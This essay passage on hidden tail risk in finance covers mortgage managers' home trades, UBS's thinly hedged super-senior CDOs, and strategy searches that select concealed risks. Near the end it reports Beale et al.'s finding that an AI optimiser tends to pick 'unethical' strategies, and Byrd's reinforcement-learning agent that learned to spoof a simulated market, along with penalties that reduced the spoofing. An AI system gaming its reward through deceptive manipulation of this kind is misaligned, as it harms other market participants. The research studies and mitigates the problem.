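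The economists gave each person an imaginary portfolio that started in 2000 with the houses he or she then owned and enough cash to pay for every later purchase. They compared its return up to the end of 2010 with what it would have earned if the person had never bought or sold again. All three groups would have done better if they had not traded. After adjusting for age, the managers' trades lowered their returns by 2.7 percentage points more than the analysts' trades did. The gap between the managers and the lawyers was smaller and could be due to chance.

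The large cash balance makes these differences look smaller than they would have felt to the people involved. When Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) halve the cash in their online appendix, the gap with the analysts doubles to about 5.5 points.

The differences among managers are harder to explain if insiders acted cynically. Managers who created and sold the securities, the people usually blamed, did 6 points worse on their own housing trades than managers on the buy side. Managers at the firms whose shares fell furthest in the crisis, including Lehman and Countrywide, did 6.7 points worse than managers at the firms whose shares held up best.

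### Could they have known and bought anyway?

The managers' house purchases don't suggest that they foresaw the collapse but were too rich to care. Their average income at the time of purchase did rise 37%, from about $246,000 before the boom to $339,000 during it, against 16% for the analysts. But that income depended on the mortgage business, so a manager who expected a collapse would also have expected his bonuses to stop, and should have bought a cheaper house relative to that year's pay. The average ratio of price to income instead rose slightly, from 3.2 to 3.4, much as it did in the other groups. The income figures come from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay, so this check is rough.

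The managers' home purchases show little sign that they planned to leave losses to their lenders. In some American states, a lender can take back the house but cannot easily pursue the borrower for the rest of the debt. A borrower there who has put down little money owns something very like a put option, because he keeps the gain if the price rises and can give up the house if it crashes. A manager who expected prices to rise in most cases but feared a crash should therefore have borrowed as much as possible and bought in those states. The managers typically borrowed about 80% of the price throughout the decade, as the analysts did, and were no more likely than the analysts to buy in those states.

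The managers sold somewhat more homes than the others in 2007 and 2008, but when Cheng and colleagues checked LinkedIn profiles, they found that almost the whole difference came from people who had lost or changed jobs (the profiles don't show which). Among people who stayed in their jobs, managers and analysts sold homes at about the same rate. Managers who left a job sold much more often than analysts who left one, which suggests that they had bought more house than they could afford without their old pay, rather than that they foresaw the crash.

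Some managers may have bet against housing in other ways. The study covers homes and mortgages but not brokerage accounts, so it would not show whether a manager who bought a beach house also sold housebuilders' shares short. The economists reply that such bets are expensive and track house prices poorly.

### The property lawyers

Federal Reserve officials, who earned no bonuses for selling mortgages, did not foresee the crash. At a meeting in May 2006, the chairman, Ben Bernanke, described the cooling of the housing boom as healthy, and most of his colleagues expected little damage to the wider economy. This suggests that intelligent people could miss the danger even without a financial incentive to overlook it.

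In their April 2012 draft, Cheng and colleagues compare 207 securitization managers with 81 property lawyers, who do seem to have been more careful. The lawyers knew the housing market from their daily work but had no direct stake in the deals.

About 23 of the 81 property lawyers owned no home in 2004 and 2005, and none of them bought one in either year. Among managers without a home, about 9% bought one in 2004 and 17% in 2005. The roughly 60 property lawyers who already owned homes sold six without replacing them in 2004 and five in 2006, proportionally more than the managers did. Between 2004 and 2010, their trades did better than the managers' by 2.6 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how the economists weighted the houses. They also did better than other lawyers by more than 2 points, so lawyers' general caution can't fully explain their results.

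The draft concludes that the crash was not simply bad luck and that the managers' beliefs were distorted. These are strong conclusions to draw from 81 people, and in particular from 23 who didn't buy a house. The published article does not include the comparison, and it allows that even someone who reasoned perfectly from everything the managers knew might not have identified the bubble.

### Chief executives and their shares

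The managers in the study priced and traded securities but did not decide how much mortgage risk Lehman Brothers should carry. The closest equivalent to the house test for the people who made that decision is what they did with their own shares.

The evidence seems to conflict. *The Wages of Failure* (Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann, 2010) examines the top five executives at each of Bear Stearns and Lehman, which both collapsed in 2008. According to Cheng and colleagues, these executives had cashed out large amounts of performance-based pay between 2000 and 2008. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) points to chief executives' heavy losses on their shares. It also finds that banks did no better in the crisis if their chief executives' interests were more closely tied to those of shareholders.

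An executive could lose heavily in the crash and still come out ahead. Suppose he receives $100 million in shares over the years, sells $60 million worth during the boom, and loses the remaining $40 million in the crash. He is still $60 million better off than if he had never worked there. This is evidence about his incentives, since he could gain from the risk even if the bank failed, but not about whether he expected the failure.

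The timing of an executive's share sales is better evidence of what he foresaw than the total sold. An executive with most of his fortune in one company has good reason to sell some shares every year, whatever he thinks of its prospects. Sales that began in 2000 can hardly show that he foresaw the 2008 crisis, but a sudden rush to sell in 2006 would be much more suspicious.

The shares that executives still held at the end are better evidence on this point, and they suggest that most did not see the collapse coming. But they are weaker evidence than home purchases, because a vice president can decide against a second home without colleagues knowing. A chief executive who sells off his shares alarms investors and looks disloyal, so he may keep them despite serious doubts.

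If executives had knowingly gambled with shareholders' money, those with more of their own at stake should have gambled less, and their banks should have done better. Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that these banks did better, which counts against that explanation. But shareholders may have wanted the gamble themselves, since creditors and taxpayers would bear part of the loss. In that case, tying an executive's pay to the share price would not restrain him.

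Shareholders may also have picked executives who sincerely believed in the boom. In a model by Bolton, Scheinkman and Xiong (2006), current shareholders hope to sell to even more optimistic buyers, so they tie pay to the short-term share price to encourage risks that appeal to those buyers. Cheng and colleagues add that such shareholders would prefer to hire optimists. This selection pressure favors managers who sincerely believe in the risks they take, and those managers will pass a test for hypocrisy.

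### A small chance of a crash

Cheng and his co-authors tested whether managers thought a crash was likely and imminent. A manager can take on hidden tail risk deliberately without believing that. The manager of the example fund puts the chance of ruin at only 2% a quarter and takes the risk anyway.

Someone with that belief might well buy a house. Suppose a manager expects prices to go on rising by 12% a year, roughly their pace from 2000 to 2006, unless a crash takes 30% off them. At 2% a quarter, the chance of a crash within a year is about 7.8%. His expected gain on the house is

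92.2% × 12% − 7.8% × 30% ≈ 8.7%,

which is still excellent before he pays any interest. He could buy a second home with his own money, fully aware of the tail, and go to work the next day to load his firm with the same risk on much worse terms for everyone else.

The checks on borrowing partly answer this, because a manager who worried about even a small risk of a crash should have tried to borrow more, so that his lender would bear more of the loss. He should also have been slightly less eager to buy than an analyst who had never thought about a crash, but the managers were no less eager. This is evidence against widespread awareness of even a small risk, though it is stronger evidence against the idea that the managers all expected the collapse.

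A house also differs from a mortgage security. These managers were not subprime borrowers (people with poor credit records), and most of their homes were outside the neighbourhoods where such people bought. A manager could have expected heavy defaults on the loans he was selling without expecting the price of his own house in Connecticut to fall. The study acknowledges that it can't isolate what the managers thought about subprime housing.

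Averages can also hide a minority who knew. If one manager in twenty had foreseen the crash and bought no house, the group's purchase rate would have been about 5% lower, a difference too small to detect in a sample of 400. The trader who wrote the parody may have been part of such a minority. The house test is evidence about the typical manager, so it can't establish that any particular person was unaware of the risk.

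### Denial

A person can also receive bad news and avoid believing it. Roland Bénabou's *Groupthink* (2013) models how this happens in organisations. It assumes that people feel pleasure or dread now about what they expect later. A banker whose salary, shares and reputation all depend on housing feels worse today if he takes a warning seriously, so he has a reason to explain it away, even though a true belief would help him make better decisions.

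As Cheng and colleagues describe the model, this wishful thinking can spread between people. If a banker's colleagues ignore the warnings and keep buying, the firm's eventual losses will be larger. Facing the facts then becomes more frightening for him, so he is more tempted to deny them too. People who already have a lot invested in an asset are the most prone to wishful thinking about it, and they tend to buy even more.

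A manager in denial would therefore buy a second home in 2005, as the managers in the study did, and might do so more readily than an analyst with less at stake in the market. A manager who had never come across a warning could do the same. Home purchase records can't distinguish denial from ignorance, and Cheng and his co-authors say that their tests do not identify why the managers were unaware.

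Property lawyers in the study, who knew about housing but had less reason to deceive themselves, did better. The sellers of the securities had the most reason to deceive themselves, and they did worse than the buyers. Both results are consistent with denial, but also with the simpler explanation that optimists were more likely to go into selling mortgage securities.

A banker in denial is hard to classify as loading tail risk either deliberately or unwittingly. When he buys, he sincerely believes that prices will hold, so under the Model Penal Code he doesn't know otherwise. But he had received the warning and discounted it because it was unwelcome. Recklessness is the code's closest category, though he may have talked himself out of any suspicion by the time he acts. Bigger bonuses for good years would give him more reason to persuade himself. Incentives can therefore produce a false belief,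 and a manager who holds it will act on it when buying his own house.

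## The AAA desk at UBS: a risk counted as zero

The house test is evidence of what mortgage bankers expected of house prices, but much weaker evidence of what they thought of the securities they handled at work. Two inquiries into the Swiss bank UBS give more direct evidence. UBS wrote off about $42.8 billion between the start of 2007 and the middle of 2008. About half of that, $21.7 billion, came from securities that its staff considered almost free of risk.

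UBS's lawyers and internal auditors ran an inquiry at the regulator's request, with help from two law firms and PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Global Custodian's *UBS Issues Shareholder Report On Write-downs*. The bank published a summary for shareholders in April 2008. In *Subprime Crisis* (2008), the Swiss Federal Banking Commission, which supervised UBS, confirmed the bank's account after its own investigation. Both had a stake in the findings, because UBS had reason to prefer a finding of error to one of fraud, and the commission had also missed the risk.

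### The safest slice

The securities were the top slices, or tranches, of CDOs, which pay investors in a fixed order. Suppose a CDO holds $1 billion of assets. Investors in the top tranche put up $600 million and get paid first. Investors in the lower tranches put up the other $400 million, earn more interest and absorb the first losses. The top tranche therefore loses nothing until the assets have lost 40% of their value. Bankers called it "super senior" because it ranked above other tranches that already had the top rating, AAA.

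This protection was weaker than it looked, because the assets in these CDOs were often slices of mortgage pools. Suppose each slice absorbs its own pool's losses between 4% and 8%, and house prices fall everywhere, so all the pools lose the same percentage.

| Loss on the mortgages | Loss on the CDO's assets | Loss on the super-senior tranche |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 5.6% | 40% | 0% |
| 6% | 50% | 17% |
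| 7% | 75% | 58% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are invented, but they show how a small rise in mortgage losses can take the tranche from perfectly safe to worthless. If local housing markets moved independently, some slices would fail while others paid in full, and the CDO would be unlikely to lose 40%. The super-senior tranche was therefore a bet against a nationwide fall in house prices.

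UBS treated the AAA rating as equivalent to the same rating on a government or corporate bond. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that the rating agencies had not allowed for this sensitivity either.

### How the desk hedged $50 billion

A desk in New York, with 35 to 40 people at its peak, put the CDOs together. It bought mortgage securities, held them in a "warehouse" until it had enough, and then sold tranches to investors. Super-senior tranches paid so little interest that few investors wanted them, so the desk kept the ones it created. *How UBS Lost Money on Super-Senior Bonds* quotes UBS's disclosure that the desk also bought $20.8 billion of super-senior tranches from other banks. Just before the crisis, the desk held $50 billion of them.

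For some of these tranches, UBS bought insurance on the whole amount. For many others it used a cheaper method, known internally as AMPS, which covered only the first 2% to 4% of any loss. The desk considered these positions fully hedged.

Euromoney's *Editors letter* explains that UBS based this on five years of prices, during which securities of this kind had barely moved. A loss of more than 2% therefore seemed practically impossible, so cover for the first 2% seemed enough.

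UBS also relied on value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. A model based on the same calm years was unlikely to show losses beyond what the hedge covered, because those years included no fall that large. The bank's systems offset each position against its hedge and counted the remaining risk as zero. According to the magazine CFO, the positions then disappeared from the VaR figures and from many risk reports.

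Suppose UBS holds a $1 billion position with 2% cover. If the price falls by 1.5%, the insurer pays the whole $15 million and UBS records no loss. If the price falls by 43%, the insurer pays $20 million and UBS loses $410 million. Thin cover hides the tail risk better than no hedge at all, because it removes the small losses that might have worried someone and barely reduces the ruinous one.

UBS wrote off roughly 43% of the whole $50 billion. The thinly covered positions accounted for about 63% of the super-senior losses up to the end of 2007.

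Full insurance was also less safe than it seemed. UBS bought it from specialist bond insurers that had promised to cover CDOs, so a collapse in CDOs would weaken the insurers just when UBS needed them to pay. The commission found that the bank had not taken this into account.

A simple limit on the face value of these holdings would have restrained the desk whatever the VaR model showed, but UBS had no such limit for most business lines. Managers even thought that completing a CDO and keeping the top tranche made the bank safer, because the tranche was hedged and the assets in the warehouse were not. UBS approved the thin hedges only after the desk had acquired the tranches, when refusing would have left the tranches unhedged.

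### A small spread and a large bonus

Super-senior tranches were profitable for UBS mainly because the desk could borrow cheaply. Standard & Poor's rated UBS AA+, so the bank could borrow at low interest rates, and it lent the money to all its businesses on the same favourable terms. A desk that bought something hard to sell paid no more interest than one that bought government bonds. Borrowing cheaply to hold an asset with a slightly higher yield is called a carry trade.

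Suppose a tranche yields 0.2 percentage points a year more than the cost of the loan and the hedge. The desk makes $2 million a year on each $1 billion, or $100 million on $50 billion. At that rate, it would need 217 years to earn the $21.7 billion that UBS wrote off. If the bank had charged the desk an extra quarter of a percentage point for tying up its money, the same trade would have lost $500,000 a year on each $1 billion, even with house prices still rising.

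*UBS and the pay problem* (Labour and Capital, 2008) reproduces the UBS report's findings on pay, which explain why such a thin margin appealed to the desk. Bonuses depended on revenue after personnel costs. UBS made no formal allowance for whether the revenue would last, and it didn't distinguish profits that came from skill from those that came from cheap borrowing.

The bank also booked the profit on many trades on the first day. If the tranche in the example keeps its spread for seven years, the bank books $14 million at once (ignoring interest), and this counts towards this year's bonuses. A loss in the third year would not directly reduce a bonus already paid.

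The same rules favoured thin cover over full insurance, because both cut the reported risk to about zero but thin cover cost less and so left more revenue. The rules also encouraged the desk to build CDOs out of riskier mortgage slices, which earned fees of about 1.25% to 1.5%, compared with 0.3% to 0.5% for CDOs built from safer slices. On a $1 billion CDO, the difference was roughly $10 million.

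UBS found that the people who held subprime positions were paid under the bank's ordinary rules, which included some deferred shares for senior staff. Rajan argued in 2005 that pay of this kind would tempt managers to hide tail risk from investors. At UBS, even the directors couldn't see the risk. According to CFO, the chairman and chief executive got their first full account of the subprime positions on 6 August 2007.

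### What people at UBS had noticed

The commission found no evidence that managers had consciously taken incalculable risks just to earn a bigger bonus, and did not find that risk controllers had recognised the danger and ignored it. In a study prepared for UBS, the University of Zurich lecturer Tobias Straumann found managers complacent but also saw no sign that they had acted like gamblers, according to WealthBriefing's *UBS Cites Cultural Failings, Complacent Management In Probing New Report*.

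The commission cites the bank's addition of more super-senior tranches in the second quarter of 2007 as proof that the managers felt safe. This is weak evidence because a trader paid on first-day profit had reason to keep buying even if he expected a crash, since the bank would bear most of the loss.

UBS's research analysts provide better evidence, because their job was separate from the trading. By 2007 they were publishing gloomy material on subprime lending, including a presentation to investors called "How Bad is 2006 Subprime Collateral?" But the commission found that even they had not expected AAA securities to suffer, and they gave no warning about those securities. So people at UBS could study bad mortgages closely and still miss the risk in the top tranche.

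There were other warnings, and people at UBS did little with them:

- In September 2006, top managers asked about the weakening American housing market. The investment bankers assured them that all was well.
- Early in 2007, the bank's treasury proposed a cap on the investment bank's hard-to-sell assets. Nothing came of it for months.
- After losses at Dillon Read Capital Management, an in-house hedge fund, the internal auditors told a risk committee that the lower tranches of a CDO could erode suddenly. The committee asked for a thorough study of the investment bank's positions, which arrived after the crisis had begun.

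Fortune's *How UBS came undone* (2008) adds that the CDO desk disregarded its own analysis of the market in the second quarter of 2007 and bought billions of dollars more, while asking for higher limits. According to an extract on lukashaessig.ch, a Swiss journalist's site, risk managers from Zurich visited New York in 2002 and reported that two UBS trading teams probably held one of the largest property books on Wall Street. That warning concerned other desks and came five years earlier, so it is weak evidence of what the CDO traders believed in 2007.

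The auditors' comment matters most because it shows that at least one group inside UBS had described how a super-senior tranche could fail, and that a committee had heard it. But someone could know about this weakness without knowing that the bank held $50 billion of these securities, and the reports that managers received left out most of that sum.

Rupert Jolley, who led the bank's inquiry, told CFO that managers had given their assurances in good faith: "The culture of the bank was to rely upon each other's word." The commission called the failure to assess and limit the risk "a grave omission" and a breach of banking law, but took no action against individuals. In Model Penal Code terms, this failure is closer to negligence than to recklessness. UBS later decided not to sue its former leaders, so it never tested that verdict in court.

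### Morgan Stanley and AIG

Traders at other firms also thought the top tranche was safe, including some who were betting against the mortgages underneath it. Howie Hubler's group at Morgan Stanley bought insurance against defaults on about $2 billion of weak mortgage securities. To cover the premiums, the group sold insurance on AAA tranches of CDOs. At a premium of 2.4% a year, insuring the weak securities would cost $48 million annually. If insuring AAA tranches brought in 0.3% a year, the group would have to insure $16 billion to cover that cost, which is about how much it insured. Morgan Stanley lost roughly $9 billion in 2007.

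Michael Lewis describes in *The Big Short* how the firm's risk managers asked the group what would happen if 10% of the mortgage money were lost. The traders objected that this could not happen, and took days to produce the answer, a loss of $2.7 billion. John Mack, the chief executive, later told analysts that neither the traders nor the risk department had imagined defaults on such a scale. Mack had an obvious reason to claim surprise, but the traders cannot simply have been ignorant of bad lending, because they had bet against weak mortgages themselves. They expected trouble in housing but thought it would not reach AAA-rated securities.

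AIG Financial Products, a unit of the insurer AIG, sold protection on nearly $80 billion of super-senior mortgage CDOs and hedged almost none of it. Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine a reasonable scenario in which it lost a dollar on those trades. He was reassuring shareholders, so his statement is poor evidence of what he believed. By September 2008, AIG needed an $85 billion loan from the Federal Reserve. American prosecutors investigated Cassano and dropped the case in 2010 without charges.

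### Manufactured or neglected?

Economists have offered two broad explanations for positions like these. *Manufacturing Tail Risk* (Acharya, Cooley and colleagues, 2010) argues that large financial firms deliberately built up exposure to system-wide disasters and held too little capital against it. Capital is shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before creditors lose anything. Under American rules then, a bank needed about $4 of capital for every $100 of ordinary mortgages it held, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA securities made from the same mortgages. State guarantees made the exposure more attractive, because creditors who expect a rescue charge little for the risk of a collapse.

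*Neglected Risks, Financial Innovation, and Financial Fragility* (Gennaioli, Shleifer and Vishny, 2012) models how neglecting a risk can lead to a mass sell-off without any deception. Investors want safe assets, and banks engineer new ones to meet the demand. Both plan for the most likely outcomes and leave out an improbable bad one. The new assets therefore seem as good as government bonds, and the banks produce too many of them. When news brings the neglected outcome to mind, investors try to sell all at once.

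The explanations predict different things about a bank like UBS.

| | Manufactured tail risk | Neglected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Internal documents | Staff discuss how to save capital and who would bear an extreme loss | Staff call the securities safe, and omit the extreme case or dismiss it |
| Hedging | The bank covers only as much as it needs to reduce its measured risk, since covering the tail would use up the profit | The bank covers ordinary price movements and sees no reason to pay for more |
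| Who holds the losses | Banks keep the risk where rules and guarantees make it cheap, and creditors or taxpayers bear the worst of it | Outside investors and banks both hold it, including the banks that designed it |

UBS's documents fit the neglect account better. Internal reports were consistently optimistic until mid-2007, and in May of that year the managers responsible still expected the business to grow considerably. UBS staff had simulated a severe fall in their risk models but dismissed the assumptions as unrealistic. The commission's published findings mention the low capital requirement but don't describe anyone choosing super-senior tranches to exploit it, or counting on a rescue.

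The thin hedges don't show whether the desk kept the tail risk knowingly. A bank might buy 2% cover because it wanted to keep the tail risk or because it believed nothing worse than a 2% fall could happen. The desk's preference for the cheaper hedging method is some evidence that it knew, but anyone who thought the two methods equally good would also choose the cheaper one.

Who held the tranches is evidence for the view of Acharya and his co-authors. Most outside investors wouldn't hold super-senior tranches because the yield was too low, but they should have accepted the going rate if everyone simply thought the tranches were safe. By the end of the boom, the CDO business depended on banks such as UBS, Merrill Lynch and Citigroup keeping the top tranches themselves. UBS could do this profitably because its borrowing was cheap and the capital charge was small. Neglect explains why UBS saw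 no danger in these securities, but it doesn't explain why UBS held $50 billion of them when a pension fund would not.

The losses fell first on shareholders, and then the public took on part of the risk. In October 2008, when UBS was in danger of failing, the Swiss government and central bank stepped in, as the Control Committees of the Federal Assembly's *The Swiss authorities under the pressure of the financial crisis* (2010) recounts. The government later sold its stake at a profit, so taxpayers did not lose money in the end.

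Acharya and his co-authors describe how a firm behaves, and a firm can respond to a guarantee without anybody in it thinking about a rescue. The guarantee lowers the bank's borrowing rate, and the bank passes that rate on to its desks. A trader sees only that one trade earns more than another. Both explanations can therefore be true of the same desk, where the rules made the tail risk profitable to hold and the traders never seriously considered it.

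### How incentives steer attention

The UBS desk could overlook the risk of a crash without anyone deciding to ignore it. A trade had to look profitable and stay within the desk's risk limits, so people worked on whatever affected either result. A cheaper hedge raised profit, so the desk looked for one. Studying the borrowers behind a tranche took time, added nothing to that year's revenue, and could only make the trade harder to justify. According to CFO, neither the desk nor its risk controllers tried to analyse the quality of the underlying assets.

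The controllers had similar reasons not to look. Traders wanted quick approvals and resented checks as tedious and obstructive. The commission thought this pressure led the controllers to do as little checking as possible, as quickly as possible. A controller who delayed a deal to ask about a nationwide housing crash would have annoyed his colleagues immediately and might not have been proved right for years.

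A rule meant to reduce risk could also move money from a risk that UBS measured into a tail risk that it didn't. Euromoney describes how UBS lowered its limit on exposure to Japan, so the staff who managed its spare cash stopped buying Japanese government bonds. They turned to American asset-backed securities, which had AAA ratings and which UBS could borrow against. The bank later wrote off $1.99 billion on its liquidity reserve, the money it kept for emergencies.

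This makes it hard to classify the desk's risk-taking as deliberate or unwitting. The published evidence suggests that most of its members didn't seriously expect the rare loss, so they took on the tail risk in a way that was closer to unwitting. But like a cynical trader, they would probably have bought far fewer super-senior tranches if UBS had charged more for the loans or left first-day profits out of the bonus calculation, even though they would have believed just as firmly that the tranches were safe.

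## A search procedure that has never seen the crash

The traders at UBS knew that house prices could fall, even if they didn't expect a fall to affect their own securities. A program that ranks trading strategies by past returns may contain no information about crashes. It can still choose strategies with hidden tail risk almost every time, and the person running it may be unaware of the risk.

### Ten thousand strategies and twenty quarters

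Suppose an analyst writes a script that generates 10,000 trading rules and tests each one on the last twenty quarters of prices. Of these, 9,900 are honest, meaning they carry no hidden tail risk. Their quarterly returns average 1%, with a standard deviation of 4%. The other 100 are loaded. They pay like the example fund, except that their returns in normal quarters vary around 3%, with a standard deviation of 1%.

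The analyst could have included the loaded rules by accident. A rule that buys shares as the price falls and sells them as it rises behaves much like a sold put option, as Lo's second fund illustrated. A script that combines simple rules at random will probably produce some rules like this.

The script then calculates each rule's Sharpe ratio, taking the risk-free rate as zero, and keeps the rule with the highest. About 33 of the loaded rules crash during the twenty quarters and score below zero. The other 67 have an average return of about 3% and a standard deviation of about 1%, so their ratio is near 3. Over only twenty quarters, luck can raise an honest rule's measured ratio well above its true value of 0.25, but the highest among the 9,900 honest rules will typically be only about 1.5. The chance that any of them reaches 3 is well under 1 in 10,000.

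| | Honest rules (9,900) | Loaded rules (100) |
|---|---|---|
| True average return per quarter | 1% | 0.94% |
| True quarterly Sharpe ratio | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Typical measured ratio | 0.25 | 3, for the 67 without a crash |
| Highest measured ratio | about 1.5 | nearly 5 |

Even the worst of the 67 survivors will probably score about 2, so loaded rules should fill the top 67 places. The script will almost certainly pick one of them, although their true average return is slightly lower than the honest rules' and their true Sharpe ratio is only about a quarter as high. This is unwitting loading in the strictest sense, because nothing in the script represents a crash.

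The loaded rules win here only because the Sharpe ratio favours smooth records. If the script ranked the rules by average return, the winner would be an honest rule that had been lucky, averaging about 4.4% a quarter. Roughly two dozen honest rules would beat the best loaded rule, which would average about 3.5%. The investor would later be disappointed but not ruined. *Great year, bad Sharpe?* (2023) derives the related result that, when returns have heavy tails, the funds with the highest Sharpe ratios in a given sample are never the ones that earned the most.

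The example also assumes that the loaded rules crash independently. In practice, one market crash might ruin all 100 together. The twenty quarters would then have a 67% chance of containing no crash, and all 100 loaded rules would survive and the script would select one of them. Otherwise, the script would reject them all. The safety of the search would then depend mostly on which five years of history the analyst happened to use.

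### Why checks for luck don't help

Analysts know that the best of many backtests (trials on past prices) is often a fluke, and they have ways to allow for it. *Is it a great Autonomous FX Trading Strategy* (2021) reproduces a theorem by Bailey and others on how long a backtest must be. Suppose someone tries N independent strategies, all of them worthless, and wants to avoid being impressed by an annual Sharpe ratio of S. The backtest needs to cover at most

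2 × ln(N) / S² years.

For 10,000 strategies and an annual ratio of 1, the formula gives 18.4 years, so five years of data would be far too little. But a quarterly ratio of 3 corresponds to an annual ratio of 6, for which the formula gives only about half a year, so the loaded rules pass the test easily with five years of results.

The loaded rules pass because their scores aren't flukes. In normal quarters these rules earn a steady 3%, and more data from normal quarters would confirm it. The theorem protects against random variation of the kind already in the record, but the danger in these rules comes from an event that the record doesn't contain.

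Some evidence suggests that real strategies look safer before launch than after. *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026) compared investment strategies' marketed backtests with their live results, using the twelve months on either side of launch. The Sortino ratio, which divides return by the size of downward movements, was worse after launch for 59% of strategies. Ordinary volatility was worse for 49%, about what chance would produce. This fits the idea that providers select strategies with flattering downside figures. But the Sortino ratio also falls when average returns fall, so the comparison can't show that the strategies carried hidden tail risk.

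### The unethical optimization principle

Beale, Battey and colleagues (2020), in *An unethical optimization principle*, give a general version of the argument. They imagine an AI that searches a large set of strategies for the one with the highest apparent risk-adjusted return. Some strategies are "unethical" in an economic sense, meaning that customers, courts or regulators may impose a penalty if they find out about them. For example, an insurer's pricing system might quote more for a driver called Mohammed Smith than for an otherwise identical John Smith. The AI does not know which strategies carry this risk.

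For a strategy s, the true return is

T(s) = A(s) − C(s) + Q(s).

A is the apparent return the AI optimises, C is the cost of the penalty, and Q is any other forecasting error. Strategies with a positive C are red and the rest are green.

If red and green strategies are equally good once the penalty is included, the red ones must have higher apparent returns, because A leaves the penalty out. Their apparent returns will usually vary more too, since penalties differ in size. An AI that picks the strategy with the highest A is therefore more likely to pick a red one than someone choosing at random.

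The paper measures this effect with an odds ratio. If η is the share of red strategies and p is the probability that the AI picks one, then

Υ = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [η / (1 − η)].

A ratio of 1 means the search adds no danger. If 5% of the strategies are red and the ratio is 10, the AI picks a red one about 35% of the time.

The size of the ratio in a very large search depends on how apparent returns are distributed across strategies. When they follow a normal distribution, extreme scores are so rare that a small advantage decides who gets them. If red strategies have any advantage in average or spread, the ratio grows without limit and the AI almost certainly ends up with a red one. When the distribution is fat-tailed, a green strategy can still win with a freakishly high score. If red scores are spread more widely by a factor of 1 + γ, and the tail thins out at a rate ν (a lower ν means a fatter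 tail), the ratio settles at

Υ = (1 + γ)^ν.

With ν = 7, an extra spread of 5% gives a ratio of only 1.4, while an extra spread of 50% gives 17.

Beale and colleagues also simulated searches over 10,000 strategies, 10% of them red, in which red strategies had a modestly higher average score and a modestly wider spread. The best strategy was red 87% of the time when scores were normally distributed, but only 21% of the time when they had very fat tails. These fat tails are at the top of the distribution of scores across strategies, and are separate from the rare losses of any single strategy.

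An unseen crash can replace the penalty in this argument. For the example fund, A is the 3% it earns in a normal quarter, T is 0.94%, and the missing cost is about 2.06%. According to the paper's appendix, red strategies are unlikely ever to be vanishingly rare, because someone could presumably tweak any ethical strategy to make it more profitable and unethical. In the same way, a manager can make almost any honest portfolio more profitable in calm markets by selling a few puts.

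The formulas carry over less well. They assume that red scores are distributed like green ones, only higher or more spread out. In the example of the 10,000 rules, the loaded scores fall into two separate groups, one near 3 and one below zero, so no single value of γ describes them. The simple version also assumes that strategies are independent, which fits poorly when one crash hits many of them together. The paper sketches a way to account for similar strategies having similar scores, but does not work it out in full.

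A more basic difference is that A excludes penalties by assumption, whereas the data may already include a crash. So the principle applies to tail risk only to the extent that the history used to score the strategies omits the loss or understates its frequency.

Beale and his co-authors suggest using the effect to find bad strategies. Inspecting every strategy by hand is impractical, but the top scorers should contain a disproportionate number of red ones. If 40% of the top scorers are red and the odds ratio is 10, about 6% of the whole set is probably red. They warn against putting much faith in the precision of such estimates.

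### Traders who misjudge risk and prosper

Markets also select among people, and they can reward a trader for a sincere mistake about risk. *The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models investors who misjudge how much returns vary. In the model, these investors can earn higher average returns than equally cautious rational investors, and they almost certainly end up with a large share of total wealth.

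A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose shares earn 6% a year more than a safe asset on average, with a standard deviation of 20%, so the variance is 4%. If an investor keeps a fraction w of his wealth in shares, that wealth grows faster than the safe asset by roughly

w × 6% − ½ × w² × 4% a year.

The second term appears because losses hurt compound growth more than equal gains help it. A cautious investor who judges the variance correctly might choose w = 0.5, and his wealth then grows 2.5% a year faster than the safe asset. An equally cautious investor who thinks the variance is half its true size will put everything into shares, and his wealth grows 4% a year faster than the safe asset. After fifty years of typical returns, he is about twice as rich as the investor who was right.

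His mistake helps him because it offsets his caution, but a much bigger mistake would not help. If he thought the variance was a sixth of its true size, he would borrow until he held shares worth three times his wealth, and his growth advantage over the safe asset would disappear.

This result applies to risks that a trader can survive. Anyone who puts his whole fortune into the example fund and leaves it there will eventually lose everything. Such strategies persist only if new people keep adopting them, or if investors bring fresh money before the old money is gone.

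Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, also question the result because the 1991 model takes prices as given. If mistaken traders came to own most of a real market, prices would reflect their mistakes and better-informed traders could profit at their expense. In models where equally patient people can trade insurance against every possible event, only traders with correct beliefs survive in the long run. When some of that insurance is unavailable, rational traders can still lose out, for example by saving less.

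*The Price Impact and Survival of Irrational Traders* (Kogan, Ross and colleagues, 2003) found that mistaken traders can affect prices long after they have lost nearly all their wealth, because they bet on extremely unlikely events. Few others bet heavily on those events, so a small amount of money can change the price of the bets. This suggests that a few traders who underestimate crashes could make crash insurance too cheap for everyone.

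### A trading agent that learned to spoof

A reinforcement learning agent can arrive at a strategy its designer never wrote down, whereas the script with 10,000 rules can only choose from a fixed list.

Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, tested this with spoofing, which American law defines as making bids or offers with the intent to cancel them before anyone accepts. A spoofer who owns shares might place large bids just below the market price. Other traders mistake the bids for real demand and pay more for shares. The spoofer sells to them and then cancels the bids.

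The experiment used a simulated stock market with about a thousand traders. Most of them traded on private estimates of the share's value, but ten predicted price movements from the visible orders, so false orders could mislead them. The learning agent used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the eventual profit from each action in each situation. The agent described its situation with seven yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it held shares or had unfilled orders. That allows at most 128 situations, and with six possible actions, everything the agent learned fits in a table of 768 numbers.

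The agent's reward was trading profit minus a small charge for each request to the exchange. Its six actions included placing a bid below the market and cancelling orders, each legal on its own. Byrd did nothing to steer the agent towards combining them.

To judge the outcome, he trained a separate neural network to recognise spoofing in sequences of twenty actions. It scored an honest hand-written strategy at 0.000 and a hand-written spoofing strategy at 0.842.

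| Learning agent | Average profit per day | Spoofing score |
|---|---|---|
| Unable to place low bids or cancel | $405 | 0.000 |
| Free to use all six actions | $61,764 | 0.755 |
| Free, but profits shrink when the score is high | $19,987 | 0.072 |
| Free, but less likely to pick suspicious actions | $21,871 | 0.043 |

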